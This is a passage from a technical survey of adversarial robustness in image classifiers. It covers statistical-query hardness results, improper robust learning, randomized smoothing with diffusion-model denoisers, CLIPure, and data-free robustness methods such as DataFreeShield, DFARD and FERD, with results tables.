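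In most cases, mathematicians cannot yet prove that a problem is hard for every possible algorithm, so the hardness proof uses a restricted model. In the statistical query model, the learner can query the average of any function ψ(x, y) with values between 0 and 1, and it receives the answer with a small error, but it has no access to individual examples. Most common learning methods fit this model, including gradient descent, in which each step uses an average over many examples.

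The task hides the difference between the classes from such averages. A small version uses two distributions over single numbers:

- A is +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2.
- B is 0 with probability 2/3, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each.

A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, as does a standard normal distribution. Someone who sees only these averages cannot tell the three distributions apart. But every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B, so someone who sees the values themselves can tell A from B even after a modest change to them. The full construction matches many more averages in the same way and blurs the values slightly.

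Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn then hide these distributions in a high-dimensional space:

1. Choose k perpendicular directions at random out of d dimensions, and keep them secret.
2. Along each secret direction, draw from A for the first class and from B for the second. Along all the others, draw from the normal distribution for both classes.
3. Add one more coordinate, equal to 0 for the first class and to a small number ρ for the second.

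The extra coordinate makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can make that coordinate useless, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions. A classifier that uses them can withstand much larger changes because the small gaps between A and B add up over k directions. A learner that can try every candidate can identify the directions from a number of examples proportional to d.

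Each statistical query gives useful information about only a tiny fraction of the exponentially many candidates, so the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise. It needs this many to find any robust classifier that is noticeably better than guessing.

The model excludes some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which uses individual examples. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe that the task is hard for such algorithms too. They point out that the only known problems that are exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for some other algorithm involve solving linear equations over finite fields, which this task does not resemble.

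Adversarial training consists of gradient steps, so it is essentially a statistical query method and should do no better than guessing on the artificial task. It does far better than guessing on CIFAR-10, so at least some robust patterns in photographs are easy enough to find. The remaining ones could still be computationally hidden, even if training succeeds on the training set, because a large network can memorise its training images robustly without finding the patterns that apply to new ones.

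Nobody has shown that natural images contain such hidden patterns. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar hardness result holds for natural distributions, and they note that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

### Predictors outside the original class

Adversarial training searches for the network with the lowest robust training error among all networks of a given design. Learning theorists call a method like this proper because the predictor it returns always belongs to the class under study. In ordinary learning, proper methods are enough for any class with finite VC dimension, since choosing the member with the lowest training error works once there are enough examples.

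Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails for robust learning. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, the lowest nontrivial value, that no proper method can learn robustly from any number of examples.

The construction uses training and test points that are far apart and all labeled +1. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few isolated places, each within the attacker's reach of one of the points, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share any of these places, which keeps the VC dimension low. An attacker can still exploit every such place, so each classifier has its own set of vulnerable points. From the training examples, a learner can tell which classifiers are safe at the points it has seen, but not which are safe at the others. For any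 sample size, there is a case where a proper method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of a robust error above 1/8, although the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for that case.

A classifier that outputs +1 for every input would be perfectly robust in all of these cases, but a proper learning method cannot return it because it is not in the class.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper method, which may return a classifier from outside the class, can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension. Their method trains many classifiers, each chosen to be robust on a small subset of the training examples, and combines them by majority vote. It picks the subsets so that the vote is correct on every training example under every permitted change. In the construction above, the classifiers are vulnerable in different places, so wherever one is wrong, the others can outvote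 it.

The guarantee is too weak to be informative about real networks, because the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, which is very large for a network with millions of parameters. The theorem also bounds only the number of examples. It assumes that the learner can find a robust classifier for each subset and check every permitted change, which are the steps that make adversarial training require so much computation.

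The class that defeats proper methods is another worst case, because real networks do not have isolated errors that no other network shares. Nakkiran's attack did find perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others, and a vote would correct such errors. However, ordinary adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and a vote among networks that make the same mistake is still wrong.

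The distinction between proper and improper learning is also less sharp for neural networks than for the classes in the theorem. A trainer can leave the original class by using a larger network, which can compute a vote among smaller ones. But the guarantee depends on each voter being trained on a small subset of the examples, and adversarial training of one large network doesn't do this.

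## Making a classifier robust with a pretrained image generator

Montasser's improper learner becomes robust through a vote among many classifiers. A vote can also combine one classifier's answers to many noisy copies of the same image, which gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness for any classifier, however it was trained. If a pretrained image generator first removes the noise from each copy, the vote can make an existing fragile classifier robust without using any images from its training set. This is the most direct challenge to the belief that robustness has to come from the task's own data.

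### Randomized smoothing

The voting method is called randomized smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it the guarantee that later work relies on. It starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and defines a smoothed classifier g by

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + δ) = c ),

where δ is random normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose the base classifier gives its most common answer on these noisy copies with probability p_A, and its second most common answer with probability p_B. Then no perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

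R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −1.28, so the certified radius is R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7, more than 40 times that radius. An attacker's perturbation within this radius therefore shifts the noisy copies only slightly compared with how widely they are spread.

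The proof asks how much harm such a shift could do, given only that 90% of the original cloud falls in class A. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the cloud by a length ‖δ‖ towards that boundary reduces the share in class A from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. At length 0.64, the share falls to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the boundary could actually be flat.

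Smoothing does not add robustness to every classifier. For a two-class linear classifier, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the distance from the image to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, with weights of ±0.01 and a score of 0.5, that distance is 0.90 with or without the noise. Smoothing helps when a network's errors are scattered close to the image but fill little of the noise cloud, because they are then outvoted.

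Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, then set p_B to 1 − p_A. They allowed at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Prediction alone, with 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on the 12% of images where the vote was too close.

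The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p_A is only about 0.9993, which certifies a radius of 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.8, so certifying a budget of 1.0 requires either more noise or many more copies.

### Why ordinary classifiers need a denoiser

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is worthless if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images. An ordinary network has never seen one. In thousands of dimensions, almost every noisy copy is far from the original, so photographs and noisy photographs form practically separate sets of inputs. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the base classifier on noisy images. Their ResNet-50 then had 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. (Goodfellow's MNIST experiment, in which noise during training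 barely helped, had no vote at test time.)

Training a classifier on noisy images requires the training set. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead left the classifier unchanged and put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it. The denoiser tries to remove the noise, so the classifier receives something close to a normal photograph. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier, and the certificate still holds. On ImageNet, at a budget of about 0.5, adding a denoiser raised the certified accuracy of a smoothed ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%.

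The denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender added, which is a well-studied problem and much easier than finding or removing the adversarial perturbation. Earlier defences that tried to remove adversarial perturbations from images failed against better attacks, whereas a certificate does not depend on the attack used.

Salman's group trained some denoisers to reproduce the original pixels, which requires only unlabelled images. They trained others so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the original, which usually worked better. When they couldn't see a classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser using substitute networks, and this let them certify predictions from four commercial image-recognition services. But they trained every denoiser on images from the task, with a separate one for each noise level.

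### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise. During training it receives images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where x is a real image and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the timestep t increases. It learns to predict the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the original image. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

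Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that someone who downloads such a model already has the denoiser that smoothing needs. The only adjustment is to find the timestep whose mix of image and noise matches σ:

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles the noise. A σ of 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5, so the equation is 0.5² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, which gives α_t = 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and gives it to the model with the matching timestep.

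They ran the model only once per copy, which gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The usual many-step process gives a sharper image, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model may introduce details that belong to another class. This randomness seems to be the main problem, because a many-step process without added noise did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, though it needed 35 times as many model evaluations. *DiffSmooth* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the single step by showing that its output approximates the average of the images the full process could produce.

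The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Custom denoiser, ordinary classifier (Salman and colleagues) | 33% | 14% | not reported |
| Best earlier method at each budget | 57% | 45% | 23% |
| ImageNet diffusion model, ordinary classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71% | 54% | 13% |

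The advantage disappears at the largest budget, where the noise is so strong that even a single step can produce signs of the wrong class. The classifiers also differ. Carlini's group used a large network with 88.6% clean accuracy, so part of the improvement comes from being able to use any strong classifier without retraining it.

They also tested why diffusion models are better denoisers than the custom ones, by training new models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. Training on other noise levels helped a model remove noise of σ = 0.5. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of the denoised images when the denoiser had trained only on that level, and 72.3% when it had trained on the full range.

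One of the CIFAR-10 experiments is directly relevant to the data view, because the diffusion model and the Wide-ResNet classifier had both trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Together they had 70.6% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.25, and 76.7% after the group fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks reached about 62% from the same images at a smaller budget of 0.14. The comparison is not entirely fair, since smoothing runs two networks thousands of times per certificate and its proof is only statistical. But it suggests that the 1-Lipschitz networks left much of the information in the 50,000 images unused, and so that their steady gain from more data overstates how much data certified robustness needs.

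### Turning a text-to-image model into a denoiser

Carlini's ImageNet denoiser was trained on ImageNet's own training images. Choi and colleagues removed this dependence with a method for users who have a trained classifier, the names of its classes, and a general text-to-image model, but no images from the task. The text-to-image model was itself trained on a large collection of images.

The pretrained generator was DeepFloyd-IF, a public model that works in stages. The first stage makes a 64 × 64 picture from a text prompt, and the next enlarges it to 256 × 256. Both stages work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion and similar models instead remove noise from a compressed representation of the image, so they cannot directly denoise a noisy photograph.

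Choi's group chose the enlarging stage as the denoiser, on the reasoning that it has learned to preserve the content of a picture and not to invent it. This stage normally takes a noisy large image, an enlarged copy of the small picture with some noise added, and a text prompt. To denoise a photograph, the method works as follows:

1. Add normal noise to the photograph and find the matching timestep t, as Carlini's group did.
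2. Give the same noisy photograph to both image inputs, with an empty class name in the prompt.
3. For the second input, state a timestep of 1.8t, as if it were noisier than it really is.
4. Subtract the noise that the model predicts, and pass the result to the classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and take the majority vote.

Step 3 has a large effect, although it looks odd. The model's second input is meant to be an enlarged small picture, which has no fine detail. A noisy full-size photograph has plenty, and overstating the noise makes the model ignore that detail. With CLIP as the classifier and σ = 0.25, replacing the correct timestep with an overstated one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 29.6% at a budget of 0.5. At σ = 0.5 and a budget of 1.0, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.6%.

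The group chose 1.8 by comparing CLIP's accuracy on a small subset of ImageNet, so the ImageNet results are not strictly free of task data. They then used this single number on every other dataset, and it can hardly explain the results there.

### Adapting both models with synthetic images

The pipeline already works without further training, but Choi and colleagues improved it with synthetic images:

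1. Generate one picture per class from a prompt that contains the class name, such as "A photo of a {class}, a type of food."
2. Fine-tune the denoiser on these pictures for 500 steps with DreamBooth, a method that ties a meaningless word in the prompt to the content of a few images. That word then replaces the empty class name. An extra term in the loss penalises the denoiser when the classifier mislabels a denoised picture.
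3. Freeze the denoiser and fine-tune the classifier to label the denoised pictures correctly.

Step 3 deals with the remaining mismatch between denoised images and the clean photographs the classifier learned from, a problem that *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses.

For CLIP on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, certified accuracy was 29.6% without adaptation, 31.8% after adapting the denoiser and 34.2% after adapting both models. On STL, a small dataset of everyday objects, adapting the denoiser alone raised certified accuracy from 55.2% to 66.0%, and adapting CLIP as well added nothing. The extra loss term seems essential, because fine-tuning the denoiser without it left ImageNet accuracy at 30.0% and slightly reduced the average certified radius. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fitting the denoiser to the classifier rather than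 from training it on images of the classes.

Using four pictures per class instead of one raised the final ImageNet figure only to 35.4%. One picture took about two minutes to generate on one graphics processor, or about 33 hours for one picture in each of the 1,000 classes. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on four processors.

### Results on CLIP

The main comparison for CLIP is TeCoA, a 2023 method by Mao and colleagues that adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on the ImageNet training set and then applies it to other tasks. The table gives averages over the eight image collections mentioned earlier. Clean accuracy is for each method's smaller-budget version.

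| Method | Clean | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 0.5 | Under attack, 1.0 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 70.3% | 4.0% | – | 1.5% | – |
| CLIP, smoothing without a denoiser | 51.5% | 24.7% | – | 7.4% | – |
| TeCoA | 65.7% | 36.8% | – | 16.1% | – |
| Text-to-image denoiser, adapted | 69.6% | 53.7% | 44.5% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

The attack was 100 steps of PGD, with gradients taken through the whole pipeline and averaged over 32 noisy copies. A better attack might lower the 53.7%, but it could not take the smoothed classifier below 44.5%, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate. On all eight collections, the certified accuracy was higher than TeCoA's accuracy under attack, even though the method used no real images of the task and TeCoA was adversarially trained on more than a million images of a different one.

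The method was much weaker on three specialised collections. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, its accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5 was 29.0%, compared with 0.6% for TeCoA. But its certified accuracy was only 11.0%, and giving the same answer for every image would score about 10% on EuroSAT's ten classes. Certified accuracy was 4.3% on photographs of diseased crops and 5.8% on skin lesions. CLIP does poorly on these tasks even without an attack (20.9% accuracy on the crops), and smoothing cannot make a classifier right about images it could not already recognise. The generator may also have been trained on few such pictures.

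### Results on an ordinary ImageNet classifier

CLIP is an unusual classifier with its own enormous training set. The tests on a standard ResNet-50 give a cleaner comparison because every row below uses the same architecture.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 0.5 | Under attack, 1.0 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 5.2% | – | 1.0% | – |
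| Same network, text-to-image denoiser | 73.0% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| Same, with both models adapted | 70.4% | 57.0% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 34.0% |
| ImageNet diffusion model as denoiser | 72.6% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 33.2% |
| Trained on noisy images, smoothed | 65.4% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training | 55.0% | 51.0% | – | 46.8% | – |

Choi and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the others. But with only about 500 test images, each figure has a standard error of around two points, so the three smoothing methods are practically tied at the smaller budget. A tie is still remarkable, because the other two smoothing methods used the full ImageNet training set. The adversarially trained network has no certificates in this comparison. At a budget of 0.5, the adapted pipeline is provably about as robust as that network appears to be, and its clean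 accuracy is 15 points higher. At 1.0, the pipeline's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 34.0% to 47.8%, so it may be well below adversarial training's 46.8%.

The second row is the most informative about why robustness is hard. The pipeline has 47.0% certified accuracy even though the ResNet-50 inside it kept its original weights. Ordinary gradient descent had therefore already taught the network to recognise about half of the images from information that survives heavy noise. The theories about gradient descent explain why such a network is fragile by itself, but they do not show that it failed to learn robust patterns.

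Clean accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.0%, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that fragile features are indispensable. Noise of σ = 0.25 should mask most patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The network may never have needed these patterns, or the denoiser may restore them by adding the fine texture that usually accompanies the shapes still detectable in the noisy image. In the second case, the classifier would still use fragile patterns, but the attacker would no longer control them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

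### The cost of using the method

Adversarial training takes extra computation once, during training. Smoothing takes it every time someone classifies an image, and a diffusion model makes each noisy copy much more expensive. On four high-end graphics processors, CLIP with the adapted denoiser gave the following results on ImageNet at a budget of 1.0:

| Noisy copies per prediction | Clean | Under attack | Seconds per image |
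|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.0% | 26.0% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 1.39 |
| 400 | 54.2% | 35.2% | 5.14 |

Using more copies improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. This trade-off is probably due to the scoring. The vote abstains more often with few copies, but when Choi's group measured clean accuracy, they classified each abstained image again with a single run of the pipeline, so frequent abstention barely lowers that score. Certifying one image with 10,000 copies took about four minutes.

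The guarantees also cover only small ℓ2 changes. Certifying against the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and in Carlini's experiments certified accuracy had already fallen to about 36% at a radius of 1.0. ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the first table. A smoothed classifier may resist ℓ∞ attacks of these sizes in practice, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

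### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the certificate from classifiers to models that answer in text about an image. The extended certificate covers changes to the image but not to the written prompt, because text has no obvious counterpart to Gaussian noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates diffusion denoisers on other tasks and at other noise levels. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features instead of using a separate classifier. This takes little computation and gives meaningful robustness, though less than the best adversarial training does. It also needs labelled images for the task.

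Most recent methods for CLIP offer no certificate and instead try to repair each image as it arrives. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates defences that update the model during testing from those that leave its weights unchanged. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which leaves them unchanged, reports that attacked images are "falsely stable" and uses CLIP's own image encoder to compute a counter-perturbation that pushes an image out of this state. Across 16 datasets, it outperformed other test-time defences that use no outside network, with little loss of clean accuracy. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) studies how CLIP's response changes with the strength of added noise, to intervene more selectively, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) is further work on test-time defences.

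*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking figures. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of the class descriptions. CLIPure cleans the image's embedding rather than its pixels. The simpler version repeatedly adjusts the embedding to make it more similar to that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a.", then classifies the result. This version needs no generator and no training on the task, and is hundreds of times faster than cleaning pixels with a diffusion model. Under AutoAttack, the paper reports 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, up from 71.7% for the best earlier result in its comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reports 72.6%, up from 59.6%.

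If these figures hold, they are a far larger advance than anything on the RobustBench leaderboard since 2017, and from a method that uses no task data. There are good reasons to wait for independent attacks. Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by showing that CLIP's embeddings separate clean images from adversarial ones, but they made those adversarial images by attacking CLIP without the defence. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step could look for perturbations whose embeddings still seem normal. The method also adjusts every input step by step before classifying it, much like the defences that RobustBench excludes.

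## Making a classifier robust with synthetic images or a robust teacher

CLIPure and the diffusion pipelines get much of their knowledge of images from a large pretrained model. Other data-free methods use only a classifier for the task. How well they work depends on whether that classifier is already robust and whether the defender has its weights or sees only its outputs.

### Borrowing images from another task

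*DataFreeShield* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who has the weights of an ordinary, non-robust classifier but none of its training images, perhaps because the images are private medical data. One obvious solution is adversarial training on images from another source.

They tested this on MedMNIST, a family of medical image collections that includes blood cells, skin lesions and abdominal scans. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on one collection, then adversarially on another. Because the collections have different classes, they used the original network's output probabilities as labels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting networks were much less robust to PGD than networks trained adversarially on the first collection. A few pairs gave slight robustness. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs also worked poorly.

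This is good evidence that adversarial training on arbitrary images is not enough, but weaker evidence about training on similar images, because blood cells and abdominal scans have little in common beyond being medical. A clinic that borrowed skin photographs from another clinic might do much better.

### Synthesising images from the classifier

DataFreeShield instead uses the classifier to produce surrogate images:

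1. Fill a batch of 200 images with random noise and choose a class for each.
2. Hold the classifier's weights fixed and change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the loss α₁·L_class + α₂·L_feature + α₃·L_prior.
3. Stop after 2,000 steps (1,000 for medical images) and start a new batch, until there are 60,000 images (10,000 for medical tasks).

L_class is low when the classifier assigns each image to its chosen class. L_prior penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. L_feature measures how far the mean and variance of each feature in the synthetic batch are from those recorded over the training images by batch normalisation, a common type of layer. The method therefore needs no training images, but it uses a statistical summary of them stored with the weights.

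Earlier methods fixed the three α values, which tends to produce images that are too similar. Lee and colleagues draw new values between 0 and 1 for every batch, so some batches match their classes closely and others match the stored statistics or are smoother. For a wide network on CIFAR-10, drawing new values raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.3% to 41.4%. Mixing or cutting up the synthetic images, a common practice with real ones, barely changed robust accuracy or reduced it.

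Robust accuracy rose with the number of synthetic images but levelled off at around 50,000 to 60,000, perhaps because all the images come from the same classifier. Producing 60,000 images from the wide network takes about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

### Training on the synthetic images

The trainer makes a copy S of the original classifier T and trains S adversarially. For a synthetic image x and its perturbed version x′, the loss is

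KL(S(x), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), T(x)) + KL(S(x′), S(x)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second teaches S to give a perturbed image the answer that T gives to the unperturbed one. The last is a penalty like the one in TRADES, applied to S's own output. T's fragility does no direct harm, because T never has to classify a perturbed image. The loss also ignores the class chosen during synthesis, since a synthetic "cat" may not look much like one.

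Synthetic images differ from real ones, so weights that are good for the first may be poor for the second. Lee and colleagues try to limit the damage by looking for a flat region of the loss, where a small shift matters less. They compute gradients on 10 or 20 batches at a time and compare the signs for each weight:

A = (number of positive gradients − number of negative gradients) / number of batches.

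If A is between −0.5 and 0.5, they leave the weight unchanged. Otherwise they update it using only the gradients that have the majority sign. With 10 batches, they update the weight only if at least 8 gradients have the same sign.

These refinements help small networks most. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, a small ResNet-20 had 2.0% robust accuracy after TRADES training on images made with fixed α values. The new loss, the varied images and the gradient rule together raised this to 22.7%. They raised the wide network's robust accuracy from 38.0% to 43.7%.

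### Results beside training on real images

The table compares DataFreeShield with adversarial training on the real CIFAR-10 images, using the same wide network and AutoAttack.

| ℓ∞ budget | Real images: clean | Real images: robust | Synthetic images: clean | Synthetic images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 86.3% | 74.8% | 91.6% | 68.1% |
| 4/255 | 82.9% | 62.8% | 86.7% | 43.7% |
| 6/255 | 77.9% | 52.2% | 81.3% | 26.1% |
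| 8/255 | 76.8% | 44.0% | 76.6% | 14.8% |

Synthetic images are a fairly good substitute at the smallest perturbation budget but a poor one at the standard budget of 8/255. At the smaller budgets, the network trained on synthetic images has higher clean accuracy, which may account for part of its lower robustness. At 8/255, the two networks have equal clean accuracy, but the one trained on synthetic images still has only a third of the other's robust accuracy.

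On the house numbers of SVHN, the wide network trained on synthetic images had 31.8% accuracy at 8/255, and the one trained on real images had 32.9%. The real-data network is a weak reference because it was probably masking its gradients, given its 68.4% accuracy under PGD. A narrower ResNet-56 reached 51.2% under AutoAttack with real images and 29.0% with synthetic ones.

The medical results also need careful reading. These are for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

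| Collection | Its own real images | CIFAR-10 photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 70.4% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Colon tissue | 49.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% |
| Abdominal scans (OrganC) | 80.6% | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| Kidney cells | 34.3% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Skin lesions | 63.0% | 42.4% | 61.9% |

The last two collections, on which DataFreeShield seems to match real data, are weak tests of robustness. About two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles, so a network that always answered "ordinary mole" would score about 67% under any attack, more than either method. On the kidney cells, clean accuracy fell from 67.6% before robust training to 32.1% afterwards, and AutoAttack lowered it by only half a point, which suggests that the network gives almost every image the same answer. The blood cells, colon tissue and abdominal scans are better tests, and on all three DataFreeShield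 recovers only part of the robustness that real images provide. On a collection of retinal scans, it did slightly worse than training on CIFAR-10.

DataFreeShield's CIFAR-10 results are probably not due to gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks were less successful than PGD, unlimited perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, and two automated adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to less than 0.1 points below the AutoAttack result. However, masking is a danger with synthetic images. When Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on the varied images with Mądry's standard loss, its accuracy was 46.4% under PGD but 0.1% under AutoAttack.

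### How a student inherits robustness

In distillation, a student can inherit robustness from a robust teacher network if it copies the teacher's class probabilities closely enough on perturbed images as well as clean ones. Matching the teacher only on clean images does not guarantee robustness. Suppose the teacher's score for the correct class stays more than 2 above every other score under any attack within the budget. If each of the student's scores stays within 1 of the teacher's on the same images, the student must also classify them correctly.

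Goldblum and colleagues introduced this approach in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020). In *MixACM* (2021), Awais, Zhou and colleagues describe it as using adversarial examples to train a small student on a large robust teacher's class scores. The method is mainly useful for networks small enough to run on phones and other devices, which gain little from adversarial training alone. It requires a robust teacher and training images.

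Awais and colleagues also prove a bound that shows what the teacher contributes. With high probability, a student's robust error on new images is at most

2·(adversarial training loss) + (8/γ)·(distance from the teacher) + (complexity term) + (small terms),

where γ is a temperature that controls how sharply scores turn into probabilities. The distance is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the student's scores and those of the best classifier built on the teacher's features, averaged over the training images. The complexity term normally covers every network that the student could become. Here it covers only classifiers built on the teacher's features, which is a much smaller family, so fewer examples may be enough for a useful guarantee.

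Measuring the largest gap requires attacking every image. Awais and colleagues prove, for two classes and under further assumptions, that losses on blends of pairs of training images are at least as large as the adversarial losses. Their method therefore trains the student on blended images and makes it match which of the teacher's features are most active. It needs real images but no adversarial examples.

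### Distillation without data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, removed the need for images with a method called DFARD (data-free adversarial robustness distillation). It requires the weights of a robust teacher and trains a small image generator from scratch alongside the student:

1. The generator turns random numbers and a chosen class into a batch of images.
2. The trainer updates the generator so that the teacher recognises the chosen class but the student disagrees with the teacher.
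3. The trainer perturbs newly generated images with ten steps of PGD and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

In step 3 the teacher classifies perturbed images, so it has to be robust for its answers to be worth copying.

The two aims in step 2 conflict, because images that the teacher recognises with great confidence reveal little about how it separates similar classes. The generator's loss is

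λ·L_class − (1 − λ)·KL(teacher, student), with λ = 1/(C·p),

where C is the number of classes and p is the teacher's average confidence. With ten classes and 50% confidence, λ is 0.2. If the teacher becomes more confident, λ falls, and the generator puts more effort into finding disagreements.

DFARD also adjusts the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes them easier to imitate. The temperature is C times the average gap between the teacher's and student's confidence in the teacher's answer, with a minimum of 1, so it falls as the student improves. The adaptive λ helped more, raising a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24.0% to 29.9%. Adding the adaptive temperature raised it to 32.1%.

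The following results are for AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (a different wide network for each dataset) | 84.9% | 53.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-18 student | 66.4% | 32.1% | 46.3% | 19.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 student | 61.2% | 27.9% | 41.8% | 17.0% |

The students keep between half and two thirds of their teachers' robust accuracy. For ResNet-18, small size explains little of the loss, because the same architecture can be almost as robust as the wide teacher. Wang and colleagues used a robust ResNet-18 as a teacher in another experiment, and it had 80.2% clean and 51.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the synthetic images or the way the student learns from them.

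Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difficulty. They derive an upper limit on the information that passes from teacher to student, and show that this limit is lower when the teacher is robust and the images are less varied. A drop in the limit does not prove that less information passes, so this is at most a possible explanation.

DFARD transfers robustness but does not seem able to create it. Lee and colleagues re-implemented it with an ordinary classifier as the teacher. On CIFAR-100 at a budget of 4/255, the student had 82.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. They worked from the published description and had to choose their own generator, but this result is expected when the teacher has no robustness to transfer.

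### Unequal robustness between classes

Average robustness can hide classes that have almost no protection. *FERD* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) compared a robust teacher with students trained by five data-free methods. The students were weakest on the same classes as the teacher, and their robustness varied more between classes than the teacher's did. Attacks also succeeded more often when they pushed an image towards certain wrong classes.

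FERD is a distillation method designed to reduce these differences. Like DFARD, it requires a robust teacher's weights, and it also uses the teacher's internal features. It makes three changes:

- **More images of weak classes.** The trainer attacks the synthetic images and measures how far the teacher's score for the correct class falls behind or stays ahead of the next best. Classes with poor margins get more images. In one run, the least robust class received a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.10 under equal sampling.
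- **Balanced fragile features.** The trainer finds the teacher's features that are most sensitive to noise, then trains the generator so that these features alone favour no class.
- **Varied attack directions.** The attack moves the teacher's output away from its original answer but also receives a penalty for concentrating on one wrong class.

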